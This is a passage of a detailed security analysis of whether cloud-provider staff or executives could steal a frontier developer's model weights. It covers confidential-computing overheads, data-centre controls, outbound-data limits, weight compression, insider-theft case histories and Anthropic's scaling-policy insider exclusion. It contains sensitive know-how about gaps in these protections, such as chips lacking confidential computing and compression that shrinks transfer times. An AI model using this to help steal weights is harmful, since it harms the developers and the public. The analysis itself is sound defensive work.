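A developer is more likely to switch the protection on if it causes little slowdown. The GPU still computes at full speed because it works on readable data, but communication takes longer. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to a B200 took about 16 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 with it off. The extra time adds up if the software sends hundreds of commands separately for every token, but matters much less if it sends them in one batch.

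The 1 to 3 per cent slowdown that they report is for well-configured systems. The range is much wider:

| Test | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, software adapted to confidential mode | One B200 | Usually under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, software as shipped | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, short answers | Eight B200s | About 14% |
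| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | About 10–13% |
| NVIDIA, answering requests | B300s | 1–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues, small model | One H200 (Hopper) | 35–63% |

The B300 figures come from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Both NVIDIA and Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, benefit from reporting a small slowdown, though their results broadly agree. Schambach and colleagues used an older chip and a model with 8 billion parameters, and the slowdown shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once, so their result is weak evidence of the slowdown for a busy frontier model on Blackwell.

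A frontier developer could afford a slowdown of a few per cent, but the cost would not be trivial. Anthropic's half-year bill for serving customers was under $3 billion. If a 3 per cent slowdown meant buying 3 per cent more of that computing, it would cost less than $90 million per half-year, a modest amount for protecting weights that cost billions to produce.

Confidential mode's restrictions may matter more than the slowdown it causes. The mode blocks the fastest way of moving data between GPUs in different servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that this makes it harder to process users' questions on one group of machines and generate the answers on another, a common way of running large models efficiently. They did not measure the effect. The mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow.

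At least one company, Tinfoil, has accepted these drawbacks and runs every model it offers inside protected hardware (Tinfoil, 2026). But the models it names from joint projects with other companies are Llama and Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download, so the hardware there protects users' data rather than the weights. There seems to be no public evidence that Claude or another closed frontier model routinely runs on GPUs with confidential mode switched on. Anthropic said in 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported the technology, which suggests that at least some copies of Claude did not have this protection then.

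### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Claude also runs on chips that the cloud providers design themselves. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and deploys models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. The post dates from after November 2025, and Google may have added support since.

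Even so, data on TPUs may not be easy to read. NCC's consultants judged a Google system that runs on TPUs to be well protected against individual insiders, though they did not examine an outside developer's weights on rented TPUs.

Nitro's limits on administrators should also apply to Amazon's servers with Trainium chips. What a technician could get by attacking the hardware would depend on two things that Nitro's login restrictions don't affect: whether Trainium encrypts its connections to the processor and to other chips, and how hard its memory is to reach.

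Even with full confidential computing on TPUs or Trainium, the developer would be relying on the provider's own hardware to keep the provider out. By contrast, when Google or Amazon hosts an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA must sign the firmware, and attestation depends on a secret that NVIDIA put in the chip.

Frontier developers now use several kinds of chip, and elsiejang1 points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. If Claude ran in confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs but not on another chip, an insider with a choice of sites could target the copies on the other chip.

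## Supervision, and what an executive's order changes

The laboratory attacks on server memory required time alone with a machine, and most also required someone with control of its software. Guards, cameras, records and colleagues make both harder to get in a working data centre. Kasten had these compensating controls in mind when he answered Habryka, and the cloud provider runs nearly all of them.

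### The controls around a server

According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an employee who wants to enter an Amazon data centre must apply, give a business reason and name the part of the building the work requires. Authorised staff review the request, and the permission expires after the time requested. Staff must also use a badge to leave a server room, and an alarm sounds if someone forces a door or holds it open. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* adds that an area access manager regularly reviews the list of people with routine access, and that supervisors watch both guards and visitors.

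Cameras at the entrances to AWS's server rooms record who goes in and when, but not what they do to a server. AWS also keeps a central inventory of its equipment, with each item's location, status and maintenance. AWS's *Data Layer* says that the company's servers can alert staff to attempts to remove data, and that a server shuts down automatically after a breach.

Google has published more about how it protects machines inside the server room. In some of its planning, Google assumes that the attacker already works on the data centre floor. It removes or disables exposed ports, monitors storage drives for tampering and sometimes locks racks inside enclosures with their own alarms. If sensors show, for example, that someone has opened both a rack door and a machine's case, the programs running there can immediately erase sensitive data, and the network can cut off the rack. Google concludes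 that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data".

If this works as fast as Google suggests, it would be a serious obstacle to anyone who opened a server while it held readable weights. But this is Google's own account of its design, and the account does not establish that the machines it rents to outside developers have all of these protections. Google also keeps some of its servers in other companies' data centres.

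Other controls apply to administrators. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive software, with no way to force a change through. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours to give more people time to see a change and block it. AWS's *Operator access* says the company also monitors staff access to customer data for anomalies and guards against attempts to bypass its controls. Google gives customers near real-time logs of its administrators' access to their data (Google, 2022).

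Outside auditors check some of this. At AWS, they may review camera footage, test the electronic locks, watch the entrances, examine equipment and test how staff dispose of drives, depending on the certification. RAND's SL3 calls for a tougher check, in which an elite outside team gets employee log-ins and tries to break in as an insider would. At SL4, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get them out.

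Providers generally do not publish who can make exceptions to these controls, so the last column of this table is an inference from how large companies work.

| Control | Who runs it | What the developer can check independently | Whether a senior manager could have it relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry control | The provider's guards and access managers | Little, unless it has its own guards or entry records | Lawfully, by approving more people for real work; unlawfully, by approving a false reason |
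| Cameras | The provider | Little, unless it has its own cameras | Lawfully, by changing coverage or how long staff keep footage, within legal limits; unlawfully, by destroying evidence |
| Hardware inventories and tamper alarms | The provider | Which chip signed an attestation, but not what is happening around it | Lawfully, for repairs; unlawfully, with false records |
| Approval by more than one person | The provider for its buildings and software; the developer for a key it keeps itself | Only approvals that go through its own systems | Lawfully, by choosing who approves; unlawfully, by pressing them to approve a theft |
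| Logged administration | The provider | The logs it receives, but not whether they are complete | Lawfully, by changing how staff review logs; unlawfully, by falsifying them |
| Traffic monitoring | The provider on its network; the developer in its own software | Traffic that its own software can see | Lawfully, by changing limits for business reasons; unlawfully, to let a theft through |
| Outside audit | A firm that the provider usually hires | The report, but usually not the tests behind it | Lawfully, by narrowing the scope; unlawfully, by misleading the auditors |

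A contract could forbid some of the changes that the table calls lawful, or require the provider to tell the developer about them. But the developer would often learn of a breach of the contract only from the provider.

RAND's SL3 partly addresses this dependence by recommending that the organisation protecting the weights, or a high-end security firm, handle physical security instead of the building's owner. When a developer rents ordinary cloud machines, the owner normally handles it. The developer could ask for its own guards and cameras in a building where it rents most of the space, but this would be much harder across dozens of shared sites.

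### One technician, a small group and a team under orders

A technician acting alone faces all of these controls in full. Entry control has to let the technician in to do the job, but it limits when and where they can go and records the visit. Opening a machine without a repair order may set off an alarm. Most of the known memory attacks also require administrator access, and a technician who copied the weights would still need a buyer or enough computing power to run the model. RAND's SL5 would make the attempt harder still by requiring another trusted person to be present whenever anyone works on the system.

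Colleagues are a less reliable safeguard. RAND cites a US defence department report on convicted employees who had taken data out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, which suggests that in most cases nobody had. The figure also excludes anyone who was never caught.

A small group can combine its members' separate access. If a technician, an administrator and the person who approves their work collude, a rule that two people must agree gives no protection. Such a group is hard to assemble because people may refuse to join, and those who refuse still know about the plan. The group also has no power over the security centre, the auditors or the next shift.

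A team acting on an executive's order doesn't have to recruit this way. The executive can assign the technician and the administrator to the same job, give them a reason to be there and tell their supervisors to leave them alone. An alarm may still go off, but the people who respond work for the same company and may accept that the job is approved.

The order has less effect on technical barriers than on guards, who can be told to look away. A server built to erase its memory when someone opens it will still do so, whoever gave the order. The executive would first need engineers to change that system, just as Amazon would need people to write, review and sign altered Nitro software. Each such barrier adds people to the scheme, often people with enough expertise to realise that something is wrong.

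To benefit from the copied weights, the company would also need some of its AI researchers to run the model, study it or train their own model on its answers. They might not know where the model came from, but they would probably wonder. Counting only the people in the data centre therefore underestimates how many could expose the scheme.

### How accomplices raise the risk of exposure

As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose that six people know about a theft and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it to someone who will act on the report. The chance that all six stay silent is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent, so the chance that at least one reports it is about 47 per cent. With twelve people, the chance of a report rises to about 72 per cent.

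This also shows why recruiting is risky for a small group. If it needs six members and only half of the people it approaches agree, twelve people will know about the plan.

An executive's order means that the staff's decisions about reporting can no longer be treated as independent, because they are all responding to the same thing. Suppose the executive describes the work as a secret security test. If the staff believe this, they have no reason to report it, but if they don't, they may all become suspicious at once. Say there is a 50 per cent chance that they all believe it, and that otherwise each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 10 per cent, but the chance that anyone reports falls to about 37 per cent with six people and 47 per cent with twelve. It cannot exceed 50 per cent however many people take part, because half the time they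 all believe the explanation.

The order can also make each person more likely to report. An instruction to take a customer's property is specific and alarming, and it may leave messages that prove who gave it. Staff may fear that the company will blame them if the theft is discovered, which gives them a reason to go to the authorities first. If the order raised each person's chance of reporting to 20 per cent, and they still decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 74 per cent with six people and 93 per cent with twelve.

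| People who know | Each has a 10% chance, independently | An order that all believe or all doubt | An order that raises each chance to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| 6 | 47% | 37% | 74% |
| 12 | 72% | 47% | 93% |

Some experimental evidence suggests staff would be less likely to report a theft their company ordered than one a colleague committed for personal gain. Schmolke and Utikal (2015) found that insiders were more likely to report misconduct that harmed them than misconduct that benefited them or did not affect them. Insiders who were harmed were also more likely to report the misconduct if it harmed the authority responsible for punishing it, which could be their employer. A technician who steals for personal gain harms the provider, and colleagues can expect the provider to want to know. If an executive orders the theft, the provider stands to gain, as do any staff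 who own its shares, and the victim is another company.

This was an experiment, not a study of data centre staff, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The second finding also concerns people harmed by the misconduct, and most of the provider's staff would not be harmed.

It also matters where employees can report a suspected scheme, because their manager may already be part of it. RAND's SL4 includes clear instructions for reporting suspected access to an outside body, for instance the FBI if a senior official is involved. RAND wrote this for AI developers, but the same channel would be useful at a cloud provider, where it could bypass the executive who gave the order. Real cases of employees and companies caught stealing secrets are a better guide than these percentages to how often such schemes come to light, although those cases leave out undiscovered schemes.

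### Limits on outgoing data

Some controls would slow a theft even if nobody reported it. If a server can send out no more than one megabyte a second, sending one terabyte takes more than 11 days. During that time someone may notice the unusual traffic, and the developer may replace the model or move it.

RAND's SL4 has a much stricter limit, enforced by hardware. Each year, all the connections out of the protected area may together carry data equal to only a small share of the weights' size (RAND's example is 5 per cent). At 5 per cent, the limit for a one-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second on average, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and unlikely to affect legitimate work much, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

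Compression weakens the limits. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink its weights 16 to 100 times, far more than the usual methods allow, with little loss of quality. The 11-day transfer might then take about three to 17 hours.

A developer can set a much lower limit on outgoing data for a server that sends only text than for one that also sends speech or video. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user who only reads text receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Adding one image and half an hour of speech raises this to about 30 megabytes, a thousand times as much.

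Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an insider who can copy the weights onto a drive, which no network limit would prevent. Limiting traffic from the servers that run the model would also do little against staff who obtained the decryption key, since they could decrypt the stored file elsewhere. To guard against this, the developer would have to control the key or also limit traffic from the storage.

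The provider also runs the network. The developer can limit what its software sends, but this does not stop someone who has taken control of the machine running that software. A limit built into the hardware is harder to remove, though the provider's technicians install and maintain that hardware.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a building designed around this problem. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connected by devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND says such centres could be built with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry would not suit every use. A developer that serves the public from many ordinary sites could not easily move everything into them.

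### Whether the theft would be worth it

How much these controls matter also depends on whether a provider would want to steal the weights. In a comment on Habryka's post, Karnofsky wrote that executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable than it was in November 2025. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely but thought the incentives could change within months.

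Habryka gave a hypothetical example in an exchange with Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, which he later quoted under the post. In it, 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best frontier model, stealing Anthropic's weights would make this 10 per cent more likely, and Microsoft puts its chance of getting caught below 10 per cent. Habryka thought the theft would then look like a "pretty good" bet. He added that even if the theft came out, the share price probably would not fall to zero and the company could probably blame it on someone.

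Habryka's numbers imply a break-even point, though he did not calculate it. If "10 per cent more likely" means ten percentage points, the expected gain from the theft is 10 per cent of 30 per cent, or 3 per cent of the company's value. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain if exposure would cost the company more than 30 per cent of its value, or more than 27 per cent if exposure also eliminated the gain.

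For a company worth an illustrative $3 trillion, the expected gain would be $90 billion and the break-even loss would be $900 billion. Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft is worth only a small fraction of that loss, so losing that one customer would not be enough to deter the theft in this example. Most of the deterrent would have to come from other customers leaving, legal penalties and damage to the company's reputation.

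The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the theft raised Microsoft's chance of having the best model from 20 to 22 per cent, the expected gain would be only 0.6 per cent and the break-even loss 6 per cent. The chance of getting caught matters just as much. For Habryka's original 3 per cent gain, the break-even loss would be about 6 per cent with the 47 per cent chance from the six-person illustration, and about 4 per cent with the 72 per cent chance for twelve people. His example therefore works only if the company can keep the team small, loyal or unaware of what it is doing.

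Hodak rejected the whole approach: "This is not some business EV calculation" (EV is expected value, the average result of a bet). He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony. He expected prison for executives and probably a criminal prosecution of the company, and mentioned the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an American law that gives victims of such thefts strong legal tools. He thought Microsoft as a whole would suffer permanent damage, and he put the chance that it had any team spying on its American corporate customers at about zero.

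Habryka replied that executives under enough pressure sometimes commit felonies. He pointed to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where he thought the company had much less to gain. He expected a theft of weights to cause a scandal of roughly that size.

Hodak's point about prison is stronger than his point about the share price. The calculation above is for the company, but the executive who gives the order would get only a small part of the gain while risking years in prison. This should make most executives far more cautious than the company's expected value suggests. The risk of prison is less likely to deter an executive whose career depends on catching up with a rival, or who believes that someone lower down would take the blame. The share-price point answers Habryka's example only if the permanent damage to the company would be large enough, and neither of them gave evidence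 about how much value Microsoft would lose.

The threat of prison also works only if someone can prove the theft. Brown and colleagues tested one way to make this easier, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the developer made each copy. Adding the mark to one layer of a small model takes a tenth of a second. The mark survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. Such a mark could identify the data centre a stolen copy came from. But a provider that used the weights in secret would not publish them, so the developer would first need enough evidence to persuade a court to let it examine the provider's models.

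## Recorded cases of insider theft and company-ordered spying

As of early December 2026, there is no public case of a cloud provider's staff taking a customer's model weights, and no public lawsuit accusing a provider's executives of ordering such a theft. The closest cases are break-ins at hosting companies, thefts of other secrets by employees, leaks by people who had permission to hold weights, and schemes that companies ran themselves.

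### The Fireworks break-ins

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises AI models for other businesses, was broken into twice in October 2026. Early in the month, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customers' accounts. In a limited number of accounts, they reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report, describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights. So outsiders have reached customers' weights at a hosting company, though neither report names the models or says whether the intruders copied a complete one.

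Later in October, criminals also attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program. The attack shows that control of a provider's systems can open a way into a customer's machines. But these were development machines, and there is no sign that they used confidential computing, so the break-in is weak evidence about a well-protected server.

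Nothing published suggests that the provider's staff took part. Greig attributes the first attack to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. According to 杨, the attackers wanted access to AI models that they could resell, and Fireworks detected the later intrusion on the day it happened.

### Employees who misused their access

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets from a cloud provider. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's TPUs, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was starting an AI company in China at the time. He acted without Google's approval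 and took his employer's designs rather than a customer's weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

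Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US government has since put sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

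Nickolas Sharp's position was closer to that of a cloud administrator. He led the cloud team at Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment. In December 2020 he used his administrator access to copy gigabytes of the company's data. He also tampered with the logs, which shows the risk of relying on logs that a suspect's own team controls. While working on the company's response to the theft, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded a ransom. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023.

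American prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of looking up users' private data for Saudi Arabia. They said one of them, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, looked into more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia before they could try him. In 2022, a jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. Both men had access to the data through their work, so Saudi Arabia had less need for hackers.

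Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, took data on more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One's storage at AWS in 2019. Thompson got in through a mistake in the bank's settings, not through employee access. Capital One had encrypted the data but said the break-in also let the intruder decrypt it. A thief could likewise decrypt model weights in cloud storage if able to send requests that the key management service (KMS) accepts. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

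The most recent case is still an allegation. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to Tucker (2026), *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. The room had no security camera at the time. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court has ordered him to stay in custody. If the allegation is true, an employee of a frontier developer was willing to plant hardware inside its offices, though a recorder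 in a meeting room is far easier to install than a device on a server's memory.

### Weights that authorised holders leaked

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone posted a download link on the internet forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the person, who was presumably an approved researcher or got the files from one.

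The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan and beat every language model except GPT-4 in one test, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch described the model as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old one. There is no public court case over the leak.

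In Mistral's case, the customer had authorised weight access, so its employee had no technical barrier to overcome. The file was also small, since a model with 70 billion parameters stored at half a byte per weight takes up 35 gigabytes, a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3. The leak shows that someone may give away valuable weights without any obvious financial motive, but it is not evidence about people who have only machine access.

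Both leaks became public because someone posted the files, which a cloud provider using the weights in secret would not do.

### Companies that spied, or stand accused of it

Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from partners, and Hodak thought it almost impossible that Microsoft had one. No public case involving Amazon, Google or Microsoft contradicts them. But leaders of other technology companies have approved or tolerated secret and unlawful methods.

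In 2005 and 2006 Patricia Dunn, who chaired Hewlett-Packard, ordered an investigation to find which director was leaking to the press. Investigators posed as directors and journalists to get their phone records. California charged Dunn, three investigators and the company lawyer who supervised the work. Dunn said she had believed the methods were legal, and a judge dismissed the case against her. One investigator pleaded guilty to federal charges. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle with the state.

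The company spied on its own directors and on reporters rather than on a rival. The case is still relevant because the order looked like a legitimate inquiry, and the lawyer supervising it was also responsible for the company's ethics. An executive who wanted a customer's weights could similarly describe the work as an approved security investigation.

The German software company SAP provides a closer example of copying a competitor's product. In 2005 it bought TomorrowNow, a small firm that offered cheap support for software made by SAP's rival Oracle. TomorrowNow's staff used customers' log-ins to copy Oracle's software and support files in bulk. Oracle argued in court that SAP's board had known about the legal risk when it bought the firm. SAP accepted liability and eventually paid more than $350 million, while TomorrowNow pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2011. A large company can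 therefore profit for some time from systematic copying by a subsidiary. However, Oracle's website was built to give files to anyone with a valid log-in, unlike a server designed to keep its operator out.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project (now Waymo), downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving in January 2016. Uber bought his new company later that year. Waymo alleged that Uber's leaders had planned this with him, which Uber denied. The two companies settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million, so no court decided whether Uber was responsible. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

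During that lawsuit, a letter came to light in which a lawyer for Richard Jacobs, a former Uber security employee, alleged that Uber had a unit for collecting rivals' secrets. This is the closest public allegation to the corporate espionage team that Habryka imagines. It's weak evidence, because it comes from an employment dispute and Jacobs withdrew the part about Waymo when he testified.

Rippling, which sells payroll software, sued its competitor Deel in March 2025, accusing it of using an employee in Rippling's Dublin office as a spy. The employee, Keith O'Brien, then said in a sworn statement that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had recruited him himself and that Deel had paid him every month. Deel denied wrongdoing and sued Rippling in turn. If O'Brien's account is true, the head of a technology company approved the theft of a competitor's secrets and needed only one insider to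 carry it out.

Unlike these companies, Amazon hosted the data of the businesses it competed with, the independent sellers who use its online shop. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020, from interviews with more than 20 former employees, that Amazon staff had used sellers' data to develop competing products. Amazon said this would break its rules. In 2022 the European Commission closed a case about sellers' data after Amazon promised not to use it to compete with them, without finding that Amazon had broken the law. A cloud provider that sells its own AI models would have much the same motive, but the employees in the newspaper's account could open the data in ordinary business reports.

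### Volkswagen

Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test was running. Habryka used the case to show that executives under pressure sometimes commit serious crimes. It is also evidence about how long a large group can keep a secret.

The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and accepted a statement of facts. According to the statement, engineers began designing the software in 2006 because they could not otherwise meet American limits. Some employees objected, but a supervisor decided to continue and told the others, in effect, not to get caught. As the scheme was being exposed in 2015, about 40 employees destroyed documents.

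American courts sentenced one engineer to 40 months in prison and one manager to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers, two of whom received unsuspended prison sentences. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who has denied wrongdoing.

A company can evidently keep an illegal project secret for years, even when dozens of people know enough to expose it. This would be very unlikely if each of them had an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. Internal objections did not stop the project because they went to managers who wanted it to continue.

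The Volkswagen comparison has limits. The engineers were working on their own company's cars, so they did not have to get past another company's security. They could treat the software as a way to meet a difficult target, and the harm was spread among millions of people who did not know about it. Cloud staff who copied a customer's weights would be taking something obviously valuable from a single company that employs security specialists to look for such theft.

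Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in the first two trading days after American regulators announced the cheating, which is roughly the loss at which the theft in Habryka's Microsoft example stops being worth the risk. The shares later recovered much of their value and the company survived, so the fall is not good evidence for Hodak's prediction of permanent damage.

### What exposed them

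The table shows who approved each scheme and how it came to light.

| Case | Who approved it | What exposed it | Time from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Nobody at Google | Google learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing, then searched his network records | About 19 months |
| Sharp | Nobody at Ubiquiti | Colleagues noticed the breach; a fault in his internet connection had left his home address in the records | Weeks for the theft, about three months for the culprit |
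| Twitter | Saudi officials, according to prosecutors | A warning from Western officials, according to press reports | About six months |
| Thompson | Nobody | An outsider saw an online post about the data and told the bank | About four months |
| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Unknown | OpenAI found the device | A few days |
| Mistral leak | Nobody at Mistral | The leaker published the weights | At once |
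| Hewlett-Packard | The chair of the board | A director resigned in protest and pressed the company to disclose it | More than a year |
| Levandowski | Disputed | A supplier accidentally sent Waymo a drawing of an Uber circuit board | About a year |
| TomorrowNow | Its managers; how much SAP's board knew is disputed | Oracle noticed unusually heavy downloads | Almost two years after SAP bought it |
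| Deel (alleged) | Its chief executive, according to O'Brien | Rippling noticed odd searches and set a trap | About four months |
| Volkswagen | Supervisors | Researchers tested the cars on the road; an employee later told regulators the truth | About seven years after American sales began |

Several of these people were discovered by luck. Waymo might not have found out about the suspicious circuit board without the supplier's mistake, and Thompson had discussed the stolen data online. The table leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, so it does not show that most thefts are discovered within two years.

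People involved in company schemes were usually slow to report them. The Volkswagen employee told Californian regulators the truth, against instructions, in August 2015. By then Volkswagen had been blaming technical faults for more than a year, and the regulators were already threatening to withhold approval for the next year's cars. The Hewlett-Packard director sat on the board that the investigators were spying on, so he had more power to object than a technician would and more reason to be angry.

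Rippling's trap shows how a company can check for spying without relying on the suspected company's records. Its lawyers sent senior people at Deel a letter mentioning a supposedly embarrassing internal chat channel, which Rippling had created for the trap. According to Rippling, O'Brien searched for the channel within hours. A developer that controlled the decryption key and the log of its use could try something similar by leaving a decoy file in a provider's storage and watching for a request to decrypt it.

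Some of these schemes left evidence that outsiders could see. Volkswagen's cars polluted on public roads, and TomorrowNow's downloads went through Oracle's website. A provider that copied weights on its own machines and used them only for internal research would leave less evidence of this kind, so the theft could be harder to discover than the schemes in the table, unless somebody involved talked.

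### How closely the cases match a theft of weights

The cases leave little doubt that some trusted employees will steal, whether for money, to start a business, to help a foreign government or for no clear reward. They can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody has published how many other employees had similar access and never misused it. The risk from any individual technician could be very low even if the list of thefts were long.

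Executives' willingness to order spying is harder to judge, since the examples come from the few companies whose conduct became public. Companies also sometimes refuse stolen secrets. In 2006 a Coca-Cola secretary and two accomplices offered confidential documents to PepsiCo, which told Coca-Cola about the offer. The FBI arrested all three, and a court sentenced the secretary to eight years in prison. The record supports Habryka's claim that an order to steal weights is not implausible, but not his figure of about 6 per cent within a year.

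Ding's two thousand pages hold roughly six megabytes of text, at about three kilobytes per page, although diagrams would add to this. One terabyte is more than 150,000 times as much. Google's failure to stop Ding for about a year shows that a cloud provider's monitoring can miss a small, slow theft by one of its own engineers, but not that Google would miss a transfer of terabytes or a technician opening a guarded server.

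Hardly any of these thefts involved the technical barriers around a frontier model. Ding, Sharp, Levandowski and the employee who leaked Mistral's model already had the files they took or log-ins that gave access to them. Thompson and the Fireworks intruders broke in from outside, but nothing indicates that they had to defeat a trusted execution environment (TEE). The public record contains no attempt, successful or failed, by a provider's employees to read a customer's weights from protected hardware.

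## What developers and regulators disclose about this risk

Habryka's dispute with Anthropic began with the company's promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to protect its weights against certain kinds of attacker. He thought the policy's list of attackers included the companies that host Claude.

### Anthropic's 2025 standard

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025 groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the security part of ASL-3, which required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. This requirement covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", internal employees, and state hackers who were not targeting Anthropic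 in particular. It excluded state operations aimed at the company, as well as about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days (flaws not yet known to a product's maker).

In a footnote to the words "internal employees", Anthropic limited its promise to guarding against "basic" insiders, who have no access to "systems that process model weights". The promise excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access, and anyone working secretly for a state.

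Until that day, the exclusion had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the expansion as a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger from these models lay in large numbers of people using them without safeguards to make weapons. It considered a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards, more likely to cause this than a theft, and thought the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk.

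Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute. He could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic had not explained what it meant by systems that process weights. If the exclusion covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might apply to a large share of the technical staff.

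Greenblatt also doubted that a company could exclude these insiders and still be well protected against criminals, who commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. He was writing about Anthropic's own employees, but the argument applies equally to an administrator's account at a cloud provider. He also disputed Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and that copies could then spread to more dangerous people.

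Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because the company did not meet the old one. The timing makes this a fair suspicion but does not prove it, and he also listed ways the company could have complied throughout. He added that other developers had made worse security commitments.

### Whether a provider's staff are insiders

Six months later, Habryka argued that "insider" meant someone who works for Anthropic, or at most one of its contractors. The text offers some support for this. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", Anthropic's explanation of the May change also refers to employees, and a separate clause covers models in a partner's environment. On this reading, Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

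Karnofsky replied that the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He had looked up "insider risk" and found a page by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support his reading. CISA's examples of insiders do include vendors and repair staff. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access, since they are all hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

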